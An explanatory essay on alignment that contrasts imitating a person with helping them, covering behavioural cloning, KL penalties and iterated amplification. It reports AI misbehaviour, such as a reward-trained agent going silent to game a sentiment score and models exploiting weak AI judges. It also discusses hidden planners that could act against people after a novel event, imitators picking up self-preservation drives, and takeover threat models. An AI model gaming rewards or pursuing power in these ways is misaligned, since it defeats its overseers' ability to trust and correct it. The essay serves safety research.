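# Copying a Person versus Helping Them: Imitation, Amplification and the Goals of the Person Served

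## What copying a person and helping a person mean

Developers can train an AI system to do what a person would do or to help that person get what they want. These two targets often produce the same behaviour. For example, a program that copies good translators also serves the people who need translations. The targets produce different behaviour when the person makes mistakes, when the machine's abilities differ from the person's, when the person is not taking the useful action, and when a good copy leaves the person with nothing to do. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed four training targets. A machine could copy the person as they are. It could predict what the person would do with more time, help or knowledge. It could infer the person's goal and help with it, or it could increase the person's control over what happens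 without guessing the goal.

### A table with two ends

Suppose a person and a robot must lift a table, which they can do only if one stands at each end. The person chooses an end at random and walks to it, and the robot then chooses where to stand.

A robot that copies the user's current choice goes to the same end of the table as the user, so they never lift it. Another robot has learned that the user goes left half the time and right half the time, and it chooses its own end at random with the same odds, regardless of what the user is doing now. It picks the free end in half of the attempts. A robot that takes whichever end is free always succeeds.

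The user in this story is competent and wants the table lifted, and either end is a good choice. Both copies are accurate, since one exactly reproduces the user's choice and the other exactly reproduces the user's habits. They fail because the right action for the second lifter depends on what the first lifter does. The stronger the user's habit, the more often the robot that draws from those habits fails. If the user takes the left end with probability p, that robot succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for a user who is equally likely to take either end, 18% for one who goes left nine times in ten, and zero for one who always goes left.

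Similar cases appear in research on robots and coding assistants. *CoHuB* (2026), a simulation benchmark for teams of humanoid robots, includes a task in which two robots carry a table down a room. Their instructions are identical except that one robot must side-step to its right and the other to its left. In another task, one robot pushes a door open and stands clear while a second leads the table backwards through the doorway and a third follows forwards at the other end. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that an assistant's actions should complement the user's, and that a program that autocompletes computer code by merely predicting the user's next action does not do this.

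### The two objectives

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, for a person or a machine; π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. The principal is the person on whose behalf the system should act. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for those whose instructions the model should weigh and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests count although the model does not work for them. A reward function is a formal stand-in for the principal's goal that gives each outcome a number, such as 1 if the table rises and 0 if it does not.

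Few people have such a function in their heads. A single number would have to capture several things that the constitution says a helpful model should attend to: the principal's immediate desires, their deeper goals, standards they would not think to mention, their right to decide for themselves, and their wellbeing.

An imitation objective scores a model by how closely its outputs match what a person does. The simplest method of this kind is behavioural cloning. Its developers record the situations a person was in and the actions the person took, and then fit a model that predicts the actions from the situations. The usual loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

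loss = − Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the person's action at step t. It rewards foresight about the person. A model that gave 90% probability to what the person did pays 0.11 for that step, and one that gave it 1% pays 4.6. The same formula trains language models. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-word prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning, in which the text so far is the situation and the next word is the action. To give a sense of scale, a model that guessed blindly among 32,000 words would pay 10.37 per word, a figure that *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) works through.

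The helping objective is the expected reward by the principal's own reward function:

J = E( Σ R(sₜ, aₜ of the person, aₜ of the machine; θ) )

Here E means the average over everything that might happen, and θ is whatever determines the principal's goal. Laidlaw and colleagues use this form, with a discount on later rewards, for assistance games, in which the machine shares the principal's reward function but cannot see it. The objective rewards outcomes the principal values, whether the principal or the machine brings them about. It has no term for whether the machine acted as the principal would have.

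We can now score the three robots both ways. The loss treats each robot's policy as a prediction of where the user stands.

| Robot | Cloning loss per attempt | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stands where the user stands | 0 | 0 |
| Draws from the user's habits | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Takes the free end | infinite | 1 |

The two columns rank the robots in opposite orders. This is consistent with the theory of imitation learning, which guarantees good results only relative to the person copied. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains that the learner never observes the reward. It aims to earn nearly as much reward as the copied person would, and the theory does not assume that this person acts optimally. Rohatgi and colleagues state one such guarantee for generated text. They show that on any quality score between 0 and 1, the copy's average falls short of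 the original's by no more than the distance between their two distributions, which is zero for an exact copy.

There is no contradiction, because these guarantees compare the person acting with the copy acting in the person's place. One person cannot lift the table alone, and neither can a perfect copy of that person. The robot in the example is instead meant to act beside the person. So imitation is best justified where a machine takes over something the person already does well, which is also where the person is most likely to become dispensable.

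### Measuring the distance between a person and a copy

Most discussions of imitation measure closeness by the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two probability distributions P and Q it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

It equals zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

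If a user goes left or right with equal odds and a copy goes left 99% of the time, the divergence is 1.61 with the user first and 0.64 with the copy first. The first figure is larger because it averages over what the user does, and half the time the user goes right, which the copy almost never does. The second averages over what the copy does, and the copy nearly always goes left, which is not unusual for this user.

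If the user instead never goes right and the copy goes right 1% of the time, the divergence with the user first is only 0.01. It is infinite with the copy first, because the copy sometimes does something the user never does.

In behavioural cloning, the average loss equals the person's own unpredictability plus D(person ‖ copy). Because the person comes first in this divergence, training presses the model hard to cover everything the person does but only lightly to avoid what the person would never do. This matters little in the example of the table ends. But if a copy gives 1% probability to deleting a company's database, which the person would never do, the loss rises by only about 0.01, however great the damage would be. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the loss has no bound when a model gives zero probability to something in the data, and that this can lead to arbitrarily bad performance.

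Neither direction of the divergence measures how much the robot helps the user. The robot that samples its actions from the user's habits has zero divergence from them in both directions, and it still leaves half its tables on the floor.

### Whom to copy

The cloning loss can be applied to anyone's actions, and in practice developers copy at least three targets: people in general, one particular user, and a skilled helper.

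Pretraining, the long initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text, copies people in general. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The model learns to imitate more than real people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a pretrained model as able to simulate a vast range of characters, including real people, invented people and fictional AI systems, and the Opus 5 corpus also includes synthetic text. Marks and colleagues write that developers "don't ultimately want predictive models". Developers pretrain this way because accurate prediction requires useful knowledge. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs the method of long multiplication, and to continue a forum discussion, it needs some representation of what the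 participants believe and want. But hardly any of the people who wrote the training text were working for the person who will later use the system.

A machine can instead copy the particular user it is helping. *SARI* (2022) does this with a robot arm that a person steers by joystick, for instance towards a fridge door. The system compares the current movement with the person's earlier sessions, works out which task is under way, and then moves the arm as that person moved it before. It copies the individual because people do the same task in different ways, and not everyone reaches for a cup in a straight line. The table problem does not arise here because there is only one arm, and the copied commands replace the user's own.

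Supervised fine-tuning usually means copying a skilled helper. It is a further round of training in which a pretrained model learns to reproduce example responses, often those of people playing the assistant's part. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* stresses that the training objective is the same as in pretraining and only the examples change. But different examples can teach the model to behave very differently. A clone trained on recordings of a helper who always takes the free end of the table will take the free end too, so the robot that had an infinite loss as a copy of the user has a loss of zero as a copy of the helper.

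Copying a helper is still imitation, although the person copied already serves someone else's goal. The loss doesn't measure whether the helper understood the user, so a clone learns the helper's misreadings along with the skill. The person copied also needs to be good at helping, which is different from being good at the task. An expert programmer working alone finishes the program. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that assistants trained to mimic experts often do the same and complete the work on their own. In their view, the resulting code may solve a different problem from the one the user had in mind, even though it usually looks realistic.

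Laidlaw and colleagues compared two of these targets in the building game Minecraft, where a simulated human builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The first assistant learned from 10,000 simulated episodes of people building, with the plan removed, so it copied builders in general. The researchers made a second assistant by fine-tuning the first on recordings of an experienced player acting as a helper. Working alone, the simulated human needed about 245 actions to place and break blocks. It needed 240 with the first assistant and 241 with the second, savings barely larger than the margin of error. With a third assistant, trained on the helping objective, it needed 179.

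In a separate study with real players, participants rated the copy of the helper 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness and an expert human helper 4.0. Human helpers can therefore be useful in this game, but the copy did not reproduce what makes them useful. The researchers had recorded only 18 building sessions, half of them with a helper, so the result is stronger evidence against copying a helper from a handful of recordings than against copying helpers in general.

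### Imitation and reinforcement in current assistants

Few researchers describe their work as imitation, but Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that it was a dominant way to train machine learning systems. Object recognition systems copy the people who label images, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. Most of these people are helpers in the sense above, as they already work for someone else's benefit. The main exceptions he saw were game-playing programs and reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Christiano thought the difficulty in scaling up imitation was less that copies would become dangerous than that copying might stop working, so that developers would replace it or add to it.

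Developers have added other training to the copying of human text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and material generated by other models, followed by further training to make the model an assistant. Anthropic also has crowd workers choose between answers. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5's training data include material from human trainers, and that it uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to think before they answer.

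Even the examples that models imitate have moved away from recordings of actual people. In May 2026 Anthropic reported training a model on a small set of chats in which it advises a user about an ethical dilemma. The company said this cut the model's misbehaviour to zero on a test where it faced such dilemmas itself while using software tools. Anthropic also trained models on machine-written stories about AI systems that behave admirably, so those models were imitating fictional characters.

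The reinforcement stage differs from the helping objective, which uses the principal's own reward function. In practice, the reinforcement score often comes from raters, or from a model of what raters prefer, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful actions. A high score therefore shows that an answer pleased a judge, who may not have been the person who needed the help.

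### Two senses of "amplification"

The literature also uses "amplification" in two senses. In the general sense, amplifying a person means increasing their power to achieve their own goals. Ellis and colleagues pursue this with a coding assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the decisions to the programmer. Iterated amplification is a specific training scheme, due to Christiano, in which a model learns to imitate a person who works with help from earlier copies of the model. The scheme may well amplify people in the general sense, but its training step is imitation, so "amplification" can refer to a way of copying people as well as to an alternative to copying them.

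Supporters of the four proposals disagree mainly about three questions. The first is whether behaviour shows what a person wants. A user who walks to the left end of the table may prefer it, may be acting from habit, or may have misjudged the table's weight, and a machine that infers goals from actions has to tell these apart. The second is what happens when a copy is imperfect, as every trained copy is. Its errors may compound or fall on the highest-stakes actions. The third is when a copy replaces the person it copies. A robot at the free end of the table still needs the user at the other end, but two robots, each trained to copy one of the lifters, can move the table without either person.

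## The safety case for copying a person

The copying robots in the table example fail because they do only what the user would do. The same restriction is the main argument for imitation, because a machine that does only what a person would do will never do anything that person would refuse to do.

### The copycat

Christiano's *Against mimicry* describes the simplest version of the idea, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it.

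Christiano thinks the most obvious objections are minor. A user has no wheels or camera feed, so it may be unclear what the user would do in the machine's situation. He imagines the user operating the machine by remote control, so that the user's outputs have the same format as the machine's. If the user is bad at the task, the copycat can imitate a user who has help from another AI. Another objection is that predicting a person is a roundabout way to solve a problem, but the predictor can use ordinary problem-solving methods. A route planner, for instance, helps to predict which road a driver will take.

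The copycat's advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plot to take over the world unless its user would, and nobody has to list the disasters to avoid or design a reward that penalises them.

By definition, an exact copy gives an action zero probability whenever the person does. An inexact copy has a weaker guarantee, which follows from Rohatgi and colleagues' result on quality scores. If a catastrophe scores 0 and every other outcome scores 1, the copy's chance of causing a catastrophe exceeds the person's by at most the distance between their two distributions. But if that distance is 1% and the copy runs a million times, the bound still allows about 10,000 more catastrophes than the person would cause.

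Christiano himself concludes that the guarantee fails, because machines can rarely match a person exactly and the closest match may be a bad one. For example, a robot too slow to copy someone's successes at stacking blocks might copy their failures instead.

### No one has ever taken over the world

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. An advanced imitator should imitate well, so anyone who predicts this outcome has to explain why its training failed so badly.

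This argument holds that greater ability makes an imitator safer, because a more able imitator should match people more closely. If developers instead train a system to maximise a reward, greater ability makes any flaw in the reward more harmful. Cohen and Hutter argue that a reward-maximiser could understand what we want and still choose its actions by their reward. They are replying to people who dismiss AI risk because they think a machine clever enough to take over would also understand what we want. That reasoning is stronger for an imitator, because its whole task is to work out what a person would do.

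History does not show that people would decline a chance to take over the world, because nobody has ever had the means to do it. A single copy with human abilities would face the same obstacles as a human, but in a 2019 post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen asked whether many fast copies of people could prevent others from building dangerous AI. He was fairly sure that seven billion would be enough, roughly one to monitor each person on Earth, and he thought real people could keep the copies under control.

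No recording shows how a person would behave as one of seven billion fast copies policing the world. In that setting, the argument depends mostly on the premise that very few people would accept extinction. That premise seems right, but copies who wouldn't accept extinction could still impose a tyranny.

### Learning to plan before learning human limits

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, objected in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a flexible model that learns to imitate people's decisions should come to contain something like a planner, because those decisions come partly from planning. The model probably won't learn exactly the right planner. For example, a person might plan only a few steps ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Such a planner could seek resources and control as means to its ends.

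The model might make this mistake because learning methods tend to be biased toward simple explanations, and unlimited planning is simpler to describe. "Achieve X" is a shorter rule than "achieve X as a somewhat lazy person would, stopping when the result is good enough". Krueger was unsure how much the problem mattered. He noted that mistakes in copying a person might be relatively harmless, and that developers could restrict their models to kinds that don't plan.

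Cohen replied in the discussion under his post. He treated the learner as a Bayesian predictor, which keeps many hypotheses about the person and gives more weight to those that predicted the person's behaviour well. One hypothesis is that the person is a superhuman planner with some goal. Such a planner would do things like take over the world, and the person doesn't, so the learner quickly rules out this hypothesis by observing them.

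This could happen quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "plans without limits" takes 20 fewer bits to describe than "plans like this person", and that the learner halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit. The learner then starts out treating the unlimited planner as about a million times more likely. If each action the person takes is ten times as likely under the human-like hypothesis, that hypothesis is nearly ten times more likely than the other after seven observed actions.

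Krueger called this "a very good argument" but said he had deep neural networks in mind, which don't keep a weighted list of hypotheses. He suggested that a network may learn through a series of "aha" moments, each producing a general explanation that later training refines. It might learn planning in one such moment and the human limits on planning only later, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

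The danger depends on what the model can do during that time. In pure imitation training, the model only assigns probabilities to already recorded actions, and nothing carries out its plans. Cohen expected that enough training, with penalties for wasted computation, would remove unwanted planners, provided that people see only the finished product. This period therefore matters most if developers deploy a model too early, or if a planner inside it can persist through the rest of training.

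Cohen and Hutter add that a learner has to account for all of its data, and a theory that people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimisers in a few would be strangely cumbersome. If a small change would turn an unlimited planner into an accurate model of a person, an advanced learner should find that change.

This works well against planners whose behavior would have differed from the person's in the data. It works less well against a planner that behaves exactly like the person until some new situation arises, because the data cannot distinguish the two. A Bayesian learner gives the hypothesis of such a planner little weight, since it has to describe both the person and the exception, but the weight never falls to zero. If the exception takes 30 bits to describe, the hypothesis keeps about a billionth of the weight of the one without the exception, so a pure imitator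 would almost never act on it.

### Whether prediction needs a goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a different worry in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He argued that an AI that only answers questions still "needs goals in order to decide how to think", although its proponents thought it would need none. Such an AI has to choose what to find out and which lines of reasoning to pursue, and a powerful process that makes those choices may have unintended effects.

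Cohen and Hutter restate this as an argument about imitators. Imitation is prediction, and very good prediction may require part of the system to direct the system's attention. That part's goal is to predict accurately. Control over humanity and its resources would help with almost any goal, so that part would seek it.

They reply that this part needs a model of what its actions affect in order to choose between them. In one possible model, its actions affect only the calculation it belongs to, and nothing matters once the prediction is finished. In another, its actions change the state of a particular computer on Earth and can affect the outside world through it. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because a calculation on a well-built computer doesn't normally affect anything outside it before it finishes. The first model is much simpler, which is a reason to expect the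 part to use it, and a part that used it would see no way to gain power.

Cohen and Hutter respond to the objection that a good predictor of people must already understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on. They argue that knowing what happens on Earth is different from knowing what would happen if that computer acted differently. A model needs an extra component to represent the effects of the computer's actions, and nothing in the training data requires one.

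This reply is fairly convincing for a system that learns only from a fixed set of recordings. It is much less convincing for current assistants, which developers later train with rewards, often while the model uses software tools. In that training, the model's choices do have visible effects outside its own calculations.

Yudkowsky restated the point in 2023, arguing that a system that can simulate a human's means-end reasoning must itself contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this but say that having the ability doesn't mean the system will act on it. An imitator might work out how someone would get computers made by sending emails and moving money. But no computers get made unless someone sends those emails, and the imitator sends them only if it predicts that the person would.

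In another version, the goal-directed part predicts well during training, so training leaves it unchanged, and it acts on its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's only useful function during training is to approve the human-like output. A component that always approved the output would work just as well, so training should gradually replace the goal-directed part with something that simple. They call this "not a knockdown argument" because it depends on how the network is built.

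Learning by imitation does not limit a model to human-level abilities. In *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can demand more skill than writing it, so training on human text does not stop a model from becoming smarter than the people who wrote it. One commenter replied that even a very able predictor would be making a prediction error if it produced text that took over the world, because none of its sources would have written such text. Both can be right, because a model may have abilities that it never shows while it only imitates. Further training with rewards could then bring them out.

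### Adding rewards to a copy

Developers who add this further training often try to keep the copycat's guarantee. They start from a model that imitates people, train it to earn reward, and penalise it for moving away from the original:

score = expected reward − β · D(agent ‖ copy)

Here the agent is the system being trained, D is the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the agent is the first argument of D, the penalty is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action the copy would never take. If the copy were exactly the trusted person, the penalty would amount to the instruction "don't do anything I wouldn't do".

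*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why penalizing an agent for diverging from a copy of a person can fail to keep it close to the person when the copy is only a learned approximation. A copy with a 1% chance of deleting a company's database, which the person would never do, still counts as a good imitation. An agent identical to that copy receives no penalty, but its divergence from the person is infinite. An agent can therefore be far from the person even when both diverge only slightly from the copy.

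An agent that seeks reward can make the gap much wider. If the copy takes some course of action with probability q, an agent that always takes it incurs a penalty of log(1/q). With an allowance of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the agent can always do something that the copy does once in 22,026 attempts.

The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator and an event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, the agent can earn almost the maximum possible reward while satisfying

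D(agent ‖ copy) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits

The K of something is the length of the shortest program that computes it. U is the reward function, v is the reward the agent aims for, and ξ is the probability the copy gave to everything that has happened so far. The constant d is small. If the event and the reward are both simple to describe, the bound can be low.

The proof uses the kind of hypothesis that Cohen's reply to Krueger doesn't rule out. For every hypothesis about the person, the imitator also considers a variant that matches it until E happens and predicts reward-seeking from then on. Observations before E can't distinguish the two, so the variant keeps its small share of the weight. A pure imitator would rarely act on the variant, but an agent that seeks reward can adopt it outright. The penalty is at most the extra bits needed to describe the variant, which came to 30 bits,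 or about 21 nats, in the earlier example.

More recordings of the person hardly help, because they only make it harder to find a simple event that has never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extremely slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous driving datasets.

They also ran an experiment in which an agent played a teacher talking to a student and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the copy the agent had to stay close to. When the agent could diverge from the copy by at most 20 nats over a whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the agent collected a neutral score of 0.5 for each empty reply. Most of the penalty for diverging came at the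 start, because the copy predicted more silence once silence had become the pattern.

With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. Still, Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

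The experiment shows that a small allowance can permit simple behaviour that is very unlike a person's. It doesn't test the whole theory, because the theorem assumes a form of ideal reasoning that no computer can carry out. Also, in the theory the behaviour is simple because it earns the most reward, but that isn't why silence was simple in the experiment.

Later studies also found problems with the penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that it controls how far a model moves from its starting point but not in which direction. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models learned to exploit a weak AI judge in similar ways even when the size of the penalty varied a hundredfold. In one case in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had reduced a model's cheating, but a strong penalty cancelled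 that improvement and cut the model's accuracy from 98% to 82%, because it pulled the model back towards its original mix of good and bad behaviour. These studies don't measure the gap between a copy and a person, so they support the practical warning more than the theorem.

Some developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length, leaves it out because such models have to move far from their starting point. A model trained this way may have begun as a copy of people, but the copycat's guarantee no longer covers it.

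### Two ways to keep the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues propose the more cautious rule "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their copy considers every still-credible hypothesis about the person and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose the person goes left 70% of the time under one hypothesis and 40% under another. The copy then goes left 40% of the time, goes right 30%, and asks a human for help the remaining 30%. If the true account of the person is among the credible hypotheses, which is very likely under the theory, the copy never overstates the probability that the person takes an action. An agent that stays close to the copy is then at least as close to the person.

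Nobody yet knows how to compute such a copy for a large model. It would also interrupt people, though less often as it learned, and it might prevent an agent from far exceeding human ability.

Cohen has since co-written a proposal that moves away from imitation, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors warn that a model trained to imitate what people write plausibly also picks up human drives, including self-preservation. Even an accurate copy could therefore be dangerous if it had these drives and more than human abilities.

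Their alternative would still learn from human text, but as evidence about the world. Training data would record that a person claimed something, and the system would estimate whether the claim is true instead of learning to continue the text as that person would. It would train only on fixed data, so it would never be rewarded for the effects of its predictions. The predictor could cause a complicated disaster only by underestimating the danger in many separate answers that fit together. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are rare and that nothing in training favours them.

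Their proof assumes that training doesn't happen to concentrate on these rare cases. They also describe what the data processing must achieve without giving an algorithm for it, and they accept that a goal-directed part could in principle exist undetected in the network. So the proposal is a plan for safe prediction whose safety still depends on parts that nobody has built.

### Safe copies and useful ones

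Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitators would probably not cause extinction. An accurate copy of a careless accountant makes careless mistakes, and a copy of a swindler swindles people. The robot that follows its user to the same end of the table also imitates perfectly, but it doesn't help. Christiano goes further and says that we don't even want a guarantee that the machine will do only what the person would do, because the most useful action may be one the person never takes.

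In 2019 Cohen answered that this complaint is "just a wish for safe AGI" (a machine with general abilities at or above the human level). He agreed that anything more capable than imitation would be better if someone could show it was safe, so his case for imitation is strongest if nobody can.

Supporters also expect copies to be useful because they can run quickly. In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, Cole Wyeth suggests that a faithful simulation of a human could speed up as computers improve and become, in effect, a superhuman safety researcher that people have reason to trust. Wei Dai, who questioned Cohen under the 2019 post, doubted that such copies would arrive in time. He argued that a safe copy has to reproduce a person's values and judgement accurately, while a dangerous system might need only a rough model of people. Cohen thought that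 taking over the world would require a good model of people too.

Even if the copies arrive in time, their speed helps only when they work on the right problem. A copy that runs a hundred times faster than the original researcher would do a century of that researcher's work in a year, but the safety case doesn't cover whether the copy's principal wanted that work done.

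## Predicting the person with more time, help or knowledge

A copy of a researcher does no better research than the original, however fast it runs. One group of proposals is meant to get past this limit while keeping prediction as the training target. The machine predicts what a particular person would do with a year to think, a staff of helpers, or knowledge they don't have.

Behavioural cloning fits a policy π(a | s), the probability that a person takes action a in situation s. These proposals aim at π(a | s, r), which also depends on the person's resources r. Recordings only show what people did with the resources they had, so there are none of a user spending a year on a task that normally takes minutes. Developers therefore have to construct examples of better-resourced behaviour or rely on a model to extrapolate from ordinary behaviour.

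### Iterated amplification

Many safety researchers lost interest in imitation because they assumed a copy could never outdo its original. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, Christiano replied, as he did for the copycat, that a machine can imitate a person who has help from AI.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a training method for tasks too large for one person to do or even judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A developer could wait ten years to see which design worked better. Reported satisfaction would be a quicker measure, but a model might learn to raise it by manipulating the people who give the ratings.

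Their method assumes that a person working with several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. The person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly from the original question. The improved model helps the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

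A small example shows how the cycle gains ground. Eight lockers each contain a card with the number of another locker:

1→4, 2→7, 3→1, 4→6, 5→2, 6→8, 7→3, 8→5

The question is where someone ends up if they start at locker 1 and follow seven cards. The person has time to open only three lockers per question. The model has access to all the cards but at first can't use them.

In the first round, the person answers only short questions and gets no useful help. For example, following three cards from locker 1 leads to lockers 4, 6 and then 8, so the answer is 8. The person answers many such questions about different lockers and sets of cards. After training on these answers, the model can find where three cards lead from any locker.

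In the second round, the person splits the seven-card question into three cards, three more cards and one last card. One copy of the model gives locker 8 as the result of following three cards from locker 1. Another gives locker 7 as the result of following three cards from locker 8. The person opens locker 7, finds the number 3 and gives it as the answer. The next model trains on answers like this one and learns to answer seven-card questions without splitting them.

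A third round reaches fifteen cards, which is two runs of seven plus one extra card. After five rounds the model can follow 63 cards, although the person has never opened more than three lockers for one question. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. It doesn't have to work as that team would, because it is trained only on the questions and final answers and may find a shorter method.

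Unlike the lockers example, choosing a transit system involves values. A person comparing two designs might ask copies of the model about costs, risks, and which neighbourhoods each design serves badly. To combine those answers, the person has to decide how much a cheaper line is worth if it leaves one district without a station. Nobody writes this judgement down as a reward function, so the model has to learn it from how the person combines the answers. This is why Christiano and colleagues say the method needs a person.

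Splitting work among copies of the model can be useful even if it is inefficient. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better than itself to imitate. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no careers or rivalries for the person to manage.

### What the experiments tested

In the 2018 experiments, a short hand-written program did the splitting and combining, and no people took part. One of the five puzzles was the locker problem, with up to 64 lockers. In the others, the model had to find the distance between two points in a network, trace a point in a branching structure to its root, work out a variable defined by a chain of other variables, and add up the values of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern.

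The researchers also trained a second model to imitate the program, so that they would seldom have to consult the program. This model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 consultations, depending on the puzzle, to learn to split questions and combine answers. Ordinary supervised learning, with the correct answers supplied, needed tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification solved all five puzzles. It was at worst modestly slower than supervised learning and used about twice as much computation per question.

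The method therefore worked without anyone supplying correct answers to the hard questions. It also needed far less from its expert, because splitting a question is easier to learn than answering it. If the same held for people, a developer could realistically ask a skilled person for a few thousand careful decisions. But the researchers chose puzzles with a known way to split them, and they say their results don't show whether people can split interesting real questions.

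Splitting a question into parts has since become a common way to get better answers from language models. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes least-to-most prompting, a method from Zhou and colleagues in which a model first breaks a question into parts and then answers them in order, with access to its earlier answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of naming the capital of the country where Albert Einstein was born, for which a system first has to find out where he was born. It adds that a system can split difficult parts recursively.

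These methods support the assumption that splitting helps. They are weaker evidence for the whole scheme, because in these methods the model does the splitting and combining and doesn't train on the result. Christiano and colleagues expected that a sophisticated enough model might also take over some of the splitting in their scheme. The person's values would then enter mostly through what the model had learned in earlier rounds, so it would matter a great deal how well that learning had preserved them.

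### Errors that pass from round to round

Each round trains an imperfect copy, and the next round builds on it. As a made-up example, suppose copying makes 1% of answers wrong in each round, and each answer needs two correct answers from the round before. If the errors are independent, accuracy over the first five rounds falls from 99% to 97%, 93%, 86% and then 73%.

Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in the locker problem. The model was always less accurate than the combination of splitter and copies it was imitating. That combination was slightly less accurate on each longer kind of question than the model was on the shorter kind used to answer it. The losses stayed small enough for the method to work, partly because the researchers moved on to larger puzzles only once the model matched at least 85% of its training answers.

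The person can also catch some errors. Someone who doubts the seven-card answer can open locker 1 first, which leads to locker 4, and then ask for three cards from there and three more. If this route doesn't also end at locker 3, one of the copies has made a mistake. The program in the experiments similarly returned a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent. In the network puzzle, it compared two suggested first steps and kept the one that the model placed nearer the destination, so it could reject a bad suggestion when the other was better.

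Such checks work poorly against an error that all the copies share. If the model has learned a slight bias against bus passengers, every copy will undervalue the bus routes, and asking the question another way will give the same slanted answer.

Yudkowsky has pressed a broader version of this objection, asking how quickly the safety of an exact copy disappears as the copy becomes less exact. He thinks it depends on how the copy differs from the person. A copy whose only difference is slightly lower intelligence would probably be fine, but one that only seems human in conversation could differ in any way its judges failed to notice.

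He also doubts that a system is good just because its parts are. Suppose a huge number of people each work for one day, long enough to learn some algebra. By following instructions, they might together carry out a calculation that designs an advanced training method for neural networks. None of them would understand the method well enough to tell whether it was dangerous, so their good intentions would not affect it.

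Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. In his view, bad behaviour comes from a process that searches for harmful results, whether or not anyone meant it to. He would start with weak models that do no such searching, combine them in ways that don't introduce it, and check each new model. The person and several copies are together more capable than the single model in training, so they should be able to examine it, including its internal workings, and notice if it is becoming harmful. He would also train separately against rare but disastrous failures.

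On this account, small errors are acceptable if an overseer stronger than the model can find the dangerous ones. Christiano considers both the oversight and the extra training hard problems, and has said he would largely lose hope if either proved impossible. The two men also disagree about how much difficult thinking can be split into pieces that people understand, which Christiano would like to settle with experiments on simple tasks.

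*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment relevant to the copying step. The researchers gave language models a trait, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. Another language model scored how strongly each model showed the trait, on a scale up to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if its score rose by at least 15 points from the fourth cycle onwards.

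When each new model started from the original model and imitated its predecessor's text, the trait usually held steady or faded. It grew in only 12 of 270 runs that used documents. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one chat experiment, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples of it, but when they started with 26, it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Where traits did grow, the writing usually got worse, and one model eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

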